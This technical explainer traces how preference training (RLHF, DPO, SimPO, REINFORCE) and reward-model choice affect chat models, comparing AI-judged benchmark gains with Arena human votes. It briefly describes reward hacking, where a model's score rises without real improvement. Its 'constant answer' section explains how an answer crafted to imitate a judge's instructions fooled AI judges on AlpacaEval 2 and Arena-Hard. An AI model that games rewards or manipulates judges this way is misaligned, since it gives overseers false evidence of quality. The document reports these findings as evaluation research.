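Preference training can only reinforce answers that the model has some chance of producing. The exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's probability under the SFT model by exp(r/β), then normalizes. Suppose the SFT model writes an excellent answer once in a million attempts, and that answer's reward is 1 higher than any other's. With β at 0.1, the excellent answer gains a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, over the others, which raises its probability to only about 2%. SFT on the outputs of a teacher that regularly writes such answers can raise it much more.

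Sharma and colleagues showed this in a toy problem with 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers centred on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Imitating 500,000 of the teacher's answers gave a higher average reward than learning from 500,000 comparisons between the student's own answers. A smaller β would move the student further but would also let it exploit errors in the reward model.

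The toy problem doesn't explain all of the results with language models. Every preference pair in those experiments included an answer from the teacher, so when GPT-4 was the teacher, the data had plenty of excellent answers to reinforce. Feedback still added little. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the base models may have limited the gains.

They tested this idea by swapping the preference data of two base models. Each row of the table is a model trained with SFT on GPT-3.5's answers and then DPO on GPT-4's feedback. The columns show which SFT model generated the answers in the preference pairs.

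| Model in training | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the base model moved each win rate by more than 23 points, while changing the source of the answers moved it by 2.6 points, which is within the sampling error. So Llama 7B's poor results were not due to uninformative preference pairs. The experiment also suggests that Zephyr may have lost little by learning from other models' answers, at least in a single round of DPO.

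### Where the finding applies

The results do not carry over directly to human feedback. People find judging easier than writing, so the SFT data they write may fall short of what they prefer. Sharma and colleagues suggest this as a reason why RLHF improves on SFT so reliably. For a language model, however, judging can take more computation than writing one answer, because the judge has to read the prompt and two complete answers before it gives a label.

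In Sharma and colleagues' account, the benefit of AI feedback depends on the gap between the judge and the source of the SFT answers. The Google experiment, in which a model improved with a judge no larger than itself, is consistent with this. Google's summarisation model had imitated summaries by Reddit users, which left room for improvement.

Imitation also requires a stronger model to imitate, and a developer whose model is already among the best may not have one. Sharma and colleagues accept that AI feedback could surpass imitation if the model sometimes writes better answers than the teacher and the judge can recognise them. Their experiments used one round of DPO on a fixed set of pairs, with base models from 2023 and early 2024. The later open recipes Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 also used strong teachers for SFT and still gained from a preference stage.

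## One Llama model trained with nine reward models and put to a public vote

Sharma and colleagues relied on an AI judge, and their preference pairs included answers from a stronger model. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) avoided both complications in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained copies of one open model on its own answers, used nine reward models to choose the preference pairs, and let Arena's visitors vote on the resulting models. The original model was also in the vote, so the ratings show how much the added preference stage changed its standing.

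### Nine rankings of the same answers

The team started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's finished chat model with 8 billion parameters. They took 7,000 prompts from Arena, 500 from the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 500 from the mathematics test MATH, and had the model write 16 answers to each. They varied the randomness setting so that the answers would differ enough to rank.

Each reward model scored all 16 answers to a prompt. The answer with the highest score became the winner of the preference pair, and an answer at a randomly drawn rank became the loser. The drawn rank was the same for all nine reward models on a given prompt. The team then trained a copy of Llama on each of the nine datasets, using DPO with identical settings. Llama had written all the answers, so no copy could improve by imitating a stronger model.

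From 10 to 16 September 2024, Arena compared the nine copies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models in its usual blind votes. Visitors cast 12,190 votes, which gives about 2,030 battles per model.

In the table, accuracy is the share of earlier Arena votes, excluding ties, in which the reward model picked the same answer as the voter.

| Reward model used | Accuracy on human votes | Arena rating (95% interval) | Rating with style control |
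|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) | – | 1,228 (1,218–1,238) | 1,229 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1,216 (1,206–1,226) | 1,209 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1,209 (1,199–1,219) | 1,203 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1,204 (1,194–1,212) | 1,201 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1,200 (1,191–1,209) | 1,197 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1,189 (1,181–1,198) | 1,185 |
| **None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the starting model)** | – | **1,178 (1,168–1,187)** | **1,177** |
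| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1,176 (1,166–1,185) | 1,171 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1,173 (1,163–1,182) | 1,170 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1,173 (1,163–1,182) | 1,170 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1,172 (1,163–1,180) | 1,170 |
| None (Llama 3 8B Instruct) | – | 1,152 (1,143–1,162) | 1,152 |

### How large the gain was

The best copy gained 38 points, so it should win about 55% of votes against the model it started from. Llama 3.1 70B, which is nearly nine times larger, was 50 points above the starting model, and its 12-point lead over the best copy is within the margin of error. The two models may still differ in capability, because an Arena rating depends on what visitors ask and which mistakes they notice.

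Five of the nine copies rated higher than the starting model. If the errors are independent, the margin of error on each difference is about 13 points, so four of the gains are clear and ArmoRM's 11-point gain could be chance. The other four copies lost between 2 and 6 points, which is too little to distinguish from no change. The nine copies gained an average of 12 points, equivalent to a 52% win rate against the starting model. The largest gain, 38 points, is probably a little too high because it is the highest of nine noisy estimates.

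The four copies that didn't improve show that another round of DPO on Arena prompts is not enough by itself. Their training used the same prompts and the same pool of answers as the successful copies, but their reward models ranked those answers differently.

The two Athene reward models ranked highest. Four of the paper's nine authors had also worked on Athene-70B, a chat model from Nexusflow, but the voting was blind, so this connection is unlikely to have affected the votes.

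Style accounts for only a small part of the improvement. When Frick and colleagues controlled for length and markdown, the best gain fell from 38 points to 32 and the ranking of the copies barely changed. Starling, by contrast, lost its entire lead over OpenChat after Arena introduced style control.

The experiment measures the effect of a second round of preference training, since Meta had already put Llama 3.1 8B Instruct through one. InstructGPT's much larger lead over its SFT version was the gain from a first round. A first round might also have added more than 38 points to Llama, but this experiment had no SFT-only version to compare. Most of the training prompts came from Arena, which probably helped the copies with Arena's visitors. The team tested only one starting model and only offline DPO, and it warns that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

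### RewardBench pointed the wrong way

Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models with high scores on RewardBench, the standard test at the time. RewardBench came out in March 2024 and has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. It measures how often a reward model gives the better answer a higher score. According to Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, most of the top models scored 60% to 70% when the test came out, and the best passed 90% within months.

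Among the nine reward models, however, higher RewardBench scores were associated with lower Arena ratings for the Llama copies trained with them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists a RewardBench score of 89.0 for OffsetBias, which raised Llama's Arena rating by 22 points. It lists 94.3 for an updated version of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, whose original version did not improve Llama's rating.

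One possible reason is that test designers often produce the worse answer artificially, for example by altering a good one. In training, a reward model has to rank 16 natural answers from the same model, which may differ only slightly. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the test. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models, they found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently improve results on seven newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

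Accuracy on human votes predicted the final rating better, with a correlation of about 0.7 across the nine rows of the table. Frick and colleagues reached 0.80 by giving more weight to the prompt categories where each reward model was weakest, perhaps because a chat model in training can exploit any weak area.

Nine cases are too few to establish how strong this relationship is. A 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.7 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the team compared dozens of measures, so the best one was likely to look good partly by chance. The relationship also has clear exceptions. OffsetBias matched voters less often than a rule that always picks the longer answer, which matched them 59.8% of the time, yet it produced a clear gain. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate than both OffsetBias and the length rule but produced no clear gain.

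### RewardBench 2

Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on the original RewardBench. The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. In one category, the prompt includes an exact constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u", and only one of the answers obeys it.

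Malik and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts how useful it is in practice. They first had an SFT model write 16 answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Across 113 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

RewardBench 2 scores were much less useful for predicting the results of training. The team trained the same SFT model with PPO 17 times, each time using a different reward model. The SFT model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a DPO version of it averaged 60.3. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all brought PPO to about the level of DPO, so a higher score within that range made little difference.

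Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse because they came from a different branch of the model family. The SFT model was Tülu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute had built on Llama 3.1, and reward models built on Meta's Instruct version of Llama 3.1 often failed to improve it. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a top reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

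RewardBench 2 scores would not have predicted the winners of the Arena experiment either. The two Skywork reward models score 75.8 and 73.1, well above ArmoRM's 66.5 and OffsetBias's 64.8, but the Llama models trained with them gained nothing. A mismatch between model families can't fully explain this, since one of the Skywork models was built on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Why an accurate reward model can fail

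A reward model's accuracy depends on whose answers it ranks. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model only on answers from models other than the target model, the one they wanted to train. It ranked 76% of pairs of such answers correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the target model. They found that reward models with this pattern trained models poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the score rises without real improvement. A public benchmark consists mostly of other models' answers, so it can miss this weakness.

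PPO and similar methods also need a reward model that separates the answers clearly. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance of an answer's score from the mean score for that prompt:

`Var = average of ( r(x, y) − mean r )²`

The average covers the answers that the chat model tends to write. Suppose half of its answers are good and half are bad. Reward model A scores the good ones 0.9 and the bad ones 0.1, for a variance of 0.16. Reward model B scores them 0.51 and 0.49, for a variance of 0.0001. Both rank the answers perfectly, but B provides very little training signal. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to Var^(−1/3), and this lower bound is about 12 times as high for B as for A.

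In their experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, a reward model that ranked answers perfectly but had low variance led to slower improvement than reward models that ranked only about two thirds of the model's own answers correctly. Low variance can't explain the four failures on Arena, though, because those DPO runs used only the order of the scores.

Some ranking errors can help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that often writes a decent answer, worth 0.8, and very rarely an excellent one, worth 1. With correct scores, training first makes the decent answer more likely and can get stuck there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the decent answer −1, training moves to the excellent one sooner. When the team trained four small language models with 13 reward models, the correlation between the reward models' ranking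 accuracy and the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Both studies used ArmoRM's scores in place of human judgement in their main experiments. ArmoRM is one of the nine reward models in the Arena experiment, where it matched only 60.6% of human votes, so the two studies' results need confirmation from people.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Many newer reward models write out their reasoning before choosing an answer, so people can check why they chose it. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which score 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2. Qwen3-8B, a chat model, kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B as the reward model. With RRM-32B, its reward also rose steadily, but its benchmark results collapsed.

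The difference was in the reasoning. On RewardBench 2, 37% of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 20% of Qwen3-14B's. In one of the paper's examples, a user has frozen during a presentation, and a reward model picks the better answer for its bulleted list rather than its sympathy and advice. Training on such judgements teaches the chat model to write lists.

Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained model's average result. When they counted only correct choices with sound reasons, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. However, they tested only a handful of reward models and used another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge which reasons were sound.

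The choice of reward model also made a large difference on the second version of Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, where training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 26.5% to between 46.6% and 60.2%. But the model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 67.6% to 67.2% with one reward model and to as low as 58.3% with another.

### Bigger reward models

Larger reward models did not consistently produce higher-rated copies on Arena. The copy trained with the 340-billion-parameter reward model was rated lowest, and the copy trained with InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 31 points higher than the one trained with its 20-billion-parameter version. Interconnects had earlier reported that a 70-billion-parameter reward model did not reliably help a 13-billion-parameter chat model under PPO.

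*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found a clearer benefit from larger reward models when the chat model kept generating new answers during training. The largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best Arena-Hard scores under style control, while one with 7 billion tended to reward longer answers. This kind of training gives a chat model more chances to find a reward model's weaknesses than DPO on a fixed set of pairs does.

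The best reward model can also depend on when training stops. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one chat model was trained with a specially trained reward model that reasons before judging. Its score peaked at 803 on the study's own scale, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a chat model trained with an off-the-shelf reward model scored 542.

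## Athene, Nemotron and Gemma SimPO, preference training added to finished models

Frick and colleagues trained their nine copies of Llama only for an experiment. In 2024, three other teams each added preference training to a finished chat model and released the result. Nexusflow, the company behind Starling Beta, built Athene-70B on Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct. NVIDIA built Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and researchers at Princeton University and the University of Virginia built Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

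Meta and Google had already used preference training on the starting models, so any gain comes from an additional round of it. All three teams reported large gains on benchmarks scored by an AI judge. Arena rates both each new model and its starting model, and its voters found much smaller differences between them.

### Athene

In April 2024, Lambert asked in Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* how long it would take anyone outside Meta to fine-tune Llama 3 70B to match Meta's own chat model on Arena. Nexusflow, which released Athene that July, had a head start because it began with Meta's chat model rather than the pretrained one.

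Nexusflow's *Llama3-Athene-70B* (2024) describes its method only as RLHF, without specifying the algorithm, the amount of data or the cost. It reports an Arena-Hard score of 77.8%, up from 46.6% for Llama 3 70B and close to GPT-4o's 79.2%. Nexusflow's reward models also produced the two largest gains in Frick and colleagues' Arena experiment.

### NVIDIA's human comparisons

NVIDIA published its preference data and reward model along with the chat model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) started with about 10,000 prompts and two answers to each. Annotators from Scale AI graded both answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. They then chose the better answer, with no ties allowed, marked it as "slightly better", "better" or "much better", and wrote down their reasons.

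Three to five people judged most pairs. NVIDIA averaged the three most similar verdicts on each pair, and dropped the pair if those three were too far apart or their average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88 after this filtering, although removing disagreements is bound to raise the figure.

Meta had about 200 times as many comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, but the labels were still probably NVIDIA's main expense. At Lambert's price of $5 to $20 per human comparison, 30,000 judgements would cost $150,000 to $600,000. Wang and colleagues list 768 chip-hours on NVIDIA's H100 for the reward model and the final chat model, or about $1,500 at $2 an hour.

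The team first trained the reward model to predict the helpfulness grades, then trained it further on the comparisons with this loss:

`L = −m · log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )`

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so one "much better" rating counts as much as three "slightly better" ratings. If the winner scores 1 point higher than the loser, the loss is 0.31 for "slightly better" and 0.94 for "much better". Meta had placed m inside σ, which would give a loss of 2.13 for "much better" and keep pushing the scores apart even though their order is already right. The finished reward model is a fifth the size of NVIDIA's earlier 340-billion-parameter one, which had failed to improve Llama in the Arena experiment.

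### REINFORCE

To train the chat model, NVIDIA used REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. The model writes four answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them, with the usual KL penalty. The algorithm then compares each score with the average of the other three:

`advantage of an answer = its reward − average reward of the other three`

Suppose the four rewards are 3, 1, 1 and −1. The best answer has an advantage of 2.67, the two middle ones have 0, and the worst has −2.67. Training makes the best answer more probable and the worst less probable. PPO instead uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, and errors in that estimate can distort the training. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why REINFORCE reached higher rewards than PPO in their runs.

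They also trained versions with DPO and PPO. The lengths in the table are averages over MT-Bench answers.

| Version of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Length in characters | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,729 | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7% |
| Best DPO version | 1,515 | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 1,843 | 8.74 | 43.8% | 58.6% |
| REINFORCE (released as Nemotron) | 2,200 | 8.98 | 57.6% | 85.0% |

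Among the four versions, those with longer answers scored higher on Arena-Hard, although the starting model's score is within the margin of error of the DPO and PPO scores. DPO made answers 12% shorter and raised scores on the other two benchmarks but not on Arena-Hard. Length can't fully explain Arena-Hard scores, since GPT-4o scored 79.3% and its answers averaged 1,752 characters on MT-Bench.

REINFORCE barely changed the model's scores on the knowledge test MMLU (from 82.2 to 82.4) and the school mathematics test GSM8K (from 91.6 to 90.9).

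### SimPO

SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference model. When a model writes an answer, what matters is roughly the average probability of its tokens, but DPO's loss measures only how far each answer's probability has moved from the reference model's. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO training, the winner had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. They therefore trained on the average itself:

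`L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|)·log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|)·log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )`

|y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ is a margin by which the winner should lead. Take the earlier pair of answers about the president, with log-probabilities of −24 for the tidy answer and −22 for the rambling one, and suppose they have 20 and 44 tokens. The averages are −1.2 and −0.5, so the model favours the rambling answer. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the quantity inside σ is −2.4 + 1.0 − 1 = −2.4, and the loss is 2.49. DPO's loss on the same pair started at 0.69.

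Dividing by length was essential. When Meng and colleagues left it out for one version of Mistral 7B, the model's average AlpacaEval answer grew from 1,868 to 2,345 characters, and its answers contained long repetitive passages. Its length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. In another version, the win rate fell by a similar amount even though the answers became slightly shorter, so longer answers were not the only problem.

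SimPO training needs less memory because it doesn't use a reference model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the saving at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model, but warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO because nothing keeps the model close to its starting point.

For the Gemma model, the team took prompts from UltraFeedback and had Gemma 2 9B generate up to five answers to each. ArmoRM, one of the nine reward models in the Arena experiment, scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the preference pair. The team bought no human labels. According to Princeton NLP's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, training took about 100 minutes on eight H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $27, excluding the cost of generating and scoring the answers. Princeton NLP's *gemma-2-9b-it-DPO Model Card* gives about 150 minutes for DPO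 on the same data.

SimPO raised Gemma's Arena-Hard score from 40.8% to 59.1% and its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%. Training with DPO instead raised them to 58.9% and 67.8%, so most of the improvement came from the data and the extra round of training rather than from SimPO's new loss.

The same approach made Llama 3 8B worse at mathematics. Training with SimPO on ArmoRM's choices raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.0% to 53.7% but lowered its score on a version of GSM8K, a mathematics test, from 78.5% to 57.4%. With half the learning rate, the model scored 77.0% on the mathematics test and still reached 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2. Gemma's mathematics did not decline, and Meng and colleagues could not explain why the two models differed.

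### The same models on Arena

The next table compares the Arena-Hard gains with Arena's ratings of 18 November 2026. Arena's formula converts the Arena-Hard scores before and after training into a gap in rating points, but the conversion is rough because the two tests use different prompts.

| New model | Arena-Hard, before and after | Equivalent gap in rating points | Arena rating, before and after | Actual gap | Expected win rate over the starting model |
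|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B | 46.6%, 77.8% | About 240 | 1,277 ± 4, 1,307 ± 6 | 30 | 54% |
| Nemotron 70B | 55.7%, 85.0% | About 260 | 1,293 ± 4, 1,299 ± 8 | 6 | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B SimPO | 40.8%, 59.1% | About 130 | 1,267 ± 4, 1,281 ± 7 | 14 | 52% |

If the errors are independent, the margins of error on the three gaps are about 7, 9 and 8 points. Athene's gain is clear, Gemma SimPO's is probably real, and Nemotron's could be chance. The models fall in the same order by places gained in Arena's listing four days later. Athene ranks 289th, 27 places above Llama 3 70B. Gemma SimPO ranks 314th, ten places above its starting model, and Nemotron ranks 298th, two places above its own.

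These gains are similar to those in Frick and colleagues' experiment, where the copy trained with ArmoRM gained 11 points, compared with Gemma's 14.

Some of the shrinkage occurs because human voters are less consistent than the AI judge. A gap of 240 points means an 80% win rate according to the judge. If human voters agreed with the judge on 60% of pairs, that would become 56% of the votes, which is close to Athene's expected 54%.

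Inconsistent voting can shrink a lead but shouldn't reverse it, and several leads on Arena-Hard did reverse on Arena. Nemotron scored 85.0% on Arena-Hard, while Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B scored 69.3%. But the full-precision version of Llama 3.1 405B has an Arena rating of 1,336 ± 4, so Nemotron should win only 45% of the votes between them. Nemotron also scored nearly six percentage points higher than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Arena-Hard, yet the same versions of those models are more than 40 rating points ahead of it on Arena.

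Gemma SimPO similarly outscored the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% compared with 55.0%, but it is 44 points behind that model on Arena. Lambert had written in Interconnects that preference training could not make a model with 7 billion parameters actually beat GPT-4, although papers reported scores above GPT-4's. Gemma SimPO's Arena rating supports that claim, at least for GPT-4 Turbo.

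### Length and formatting

Longer and more heavily formatted answers probably explain much of the discrepancy. Nemotron's MT-Bench answers were 27% longer than its starting model's. Gemma SimPO's were 17% longer on AlpacaEval and 27% longer on Arena-Hard.

Arena's voters liked Nemotron's style too. According to NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Instruct*, the model ranked 9th on Arena without style control on 24 October 2024, but 26th with it. The November 2026 ratings very probably include style control, Arena's default for chat, so they exclude most of the effect of length and formatting. Scores on the original Arena-Hard include that effect in full. The AI judge and the voters may therefore have agreed about the answers more than the table suggests.

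Meng and colleagues found further signs that Arena-Hard rewards length when they compared SimPO with CPO, another method without a reference model, on a version of Mistral 7B. The CPO model scored slightly higher than the SimPO model on Arena-Hard (22.6% to 21.0%) but lower on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length (23.8% to 32.1%). Its answers were about 50% longer on both benchmarks.

Length alone can also produce most of the apparent benefit of RLHF. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reward model with a reward based only on answer length, and training on it reproduced most of the improvement over the SFT model. Li and colleagues' 2024 analysis of Arena votes pointed to length as the strongest stylistic influence.

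In Interconnects, Lambert traces such habits to public datasets in which GPT-4 tends to choose answers like its own, which are often long and neatly formatted. The KL penalty doesn't stop a model from learning this style, because a large model can change its style a lot while staying close to the reference model on the data used to measure the difference.

Nemotron's labels came from people, so GPT-4's preferences can't have entered through them. NVIDIA told its annotators to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied answers. But it also told them to mark an answer as "much better" for major differences in readability and formatting, the same grade as for a correct answer over an incorrect one. A reward model trained on those labels can learn to give well-organised answers a large bonus, and REINFORCE will optimise the model for that bonus on every prompt.

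GPT-4 Turbo did influence Nemotron later, when Wang and colleagues used it as the MT-Bench judge to help choose which saved version of the model to keep. A related GPT-4 Turbo model judged Arena-Hard.

AlpacaEval's length correction doesn't adjust for formatting. Wang and colleagues take Nemotron's high length-controlled score as a sign that its additional text is meaningful. The score does show that the judge didn't prefer the answers only for their length, but it may have favored their headings, bold type and lists. Wang and colleagues also caution that GPT-4 Turbo may be too weak to judge models as good as GPT-4o.

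### A constant answer that wins

An AI judge can make much larger errors than a preference for lists would explain. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt. They wrote the answer to resemble part of the judge's instructions so that the judge would misread where one answer ended and the next began. An automatic search then found extra text that made the trick work better.

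The constant answer had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard, above Athene and two points below Nemotron. Human voters would reject it because it ignores what they asked.

There is no evidence that Nexusflow, NVIDIA or the SimPO team did anything like this. Their models answer the questions, and voters rate all three at least as highly as the models they came from. But after the attack, it is hard to treat a high score from an AI judge as evidence of quality unless people have also checked the answers. The attack also shows that correcting for length does not protect against other ways of inflating a score.

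### When formatting helps the reader

Some of what style control removes is useful to readers. Lambert argues that style is intertwined with information and that a model people enjoy more provides real value. He writes that the Llama 3 models rated highly on Arena partly because they had a more entertaining personality. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, from the RLHF Book, still listed direct answers, a concise and helpful style, and markdown formatting in 2026 among the changes that made chat models usable every day.

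Nemotron's answer to a popular test question supports him. Asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", Nemotron listed the ten letters by number and correctly counted three. The starting model, the DPO and PPO versions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all answered two. The list made Nemotron's answer longer and more formatted, but it probably also made it right, so style control would count some of that improvement as style.

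An answer from a SimPO version of Llama 3 8B is less convincing. Asked what language people speak in Argentina, the model named Rioplatense Spanish, then added a numbered list on pronouns, slang and pronunciation. Meng and colleagues present this as better formatted and more detailed than GPT-4 Turbo's single paragraph. A student of Spanish might agree, but someone who wanted a one-word answer has to read and pay for the extra text.

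The raw Arena rating includes voters' liking for such answers, so it may be more useful to a developer choosing a model for customers. The style-controlled rating is a safer estimate of how much the content improved, and by that measure Nemotron gained little or nothing.

### Later data and later models

NVIDIA's next dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), contains more than 40,000 human-labelled comparisons covering science, coding and several languages as well as general chat. On coding and science questions, annotators can more often choose an answer because it is correct, so style should influence their choices less.

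In its later models, NVIDIA also changed much more than the preference stage. Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B v1.5, from 2025, has an Arena rating of 1,343 ± 10, 25 points above Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the model it came from. NVIDIA had also made the model smaller and trained it on reasoning tasks, so the gain can't be attributed to the preference data alone.

Gemma SimPO was the highest-rated model with fewer than 10 billion parameters in September 2024. Google's Gemma 3 4B, released in March 2025, has less than half as many parameters and is now rated 22 points higher.

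## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, open recipes measured stage by stage

For Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI started from pretrained models and published the weights after every stage, so anyone can measure each stage's gain by running the SFT, DPO and final versions on the same tests. The gains of Athene, Nemotron and Gemma SimPO don't show what a first preference stage adds, because all three started from chat models that Meta or Google had already trained on preferences.

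*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used similar stages on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that the institute had pretrained itself. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF textbook, worked on both.

### The Tülu 3 recipe

The SFT stage used 939,344 prompts. The team kept answers written by people or leading models, and used GPT-4o to write new ones where an answer was missing or came from a weaker model.

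For the preference stage, the team built pairs from rated answers, as Zephyr's developers had done with UltraFeedback. This time, newer models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o rated them for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. This produced 271,409 pairs for the 8B model (8 billion parameters) and 334,302 for the 70B model. In 19,444 of the pairs, one answer came from Tülu 3's own SFT model. Adding such pairs gave better results than using other models' answers alone.

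The team trained on these pairs with a version of DPO that divides each answer's log ratio by its length in tokens:

`L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|)·log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − (β/|y_l|)·log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )`

In plain DPO, a long answer can build up a large log ratio from tiny changes to many tokens. In the earlier example about the president, the tidy answer has a log ratio of 3 over 20 tokens, and the rambling one has −5 over 44 tokens. Per token, the changes are 0.15 and −0.11, so the tidy answer has moved more, although its total change is smaller. With the team's β of 5, the margin is 5 × (0.15 + 0.11) = 1.3, and the loss is 0.24.

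The last stage was RLVR, a name Lambert and colleagues introduced in this project. It keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a program. An answer gets 10 points if the program finds it correct and 0 if not. The 29,946 prompts were school mathematics problems, competition problems and requests with checkable constraints, such as writing exactly three paragraphs.

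### What each stage added to Tülu 3

The table shows the main results. PopQA tests knowledge of obscure people and things, IFEval tests whether answers meet exact constraints, and HumanEval tests coding. The safety score is the average of six tests.

| Test | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B final | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
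| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |

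DPO's largest gain was on AlpacaEval 2, the only one of the twelve tests that measures which answer a judge prefers. That test accounts for 43% of DPO's gain in the 8B model's average and 54% in the 70B model's. On the other eleven tests, the average gain was 2.6 points at 8B and 1.8 at 70B. The 70B model's rise on AlpacaEval 2 would be about 176 points on Arena's scale, the same as InstructGPT's lead over its own SFT version. But InstructGPT was judged by people, while AlpacaEval 2 uses an AI judge, and AI-judged gains of this size have shrunk a great deal in public votes.

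DPO also raised the MATH score by 9 to 10 points, so it changed more than style, though part of that gain may be specific to the test. On DeepMind Mathematics, one of the benchmarks whose scores the team did not look at while developing the recipe, DPO raised the 8B model only from 32.3 to 33.0 and lowered the 70B model slightly, from 49.7 to 49.4. Lambert and colleagues suspect a formatting problem. MATH often requires answers in the typesetting language LaTeX, and the models also used it where nobody had asked for it, which disrupted their reasoning and interfered with the program that extracts the answer.

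Other gains held up better. On AGIEval, a collection of exam questions the team had also set aside, DPO raised the 8B model from 56.2 to 61.8 and the 70B model from 73.2 to 75.0.

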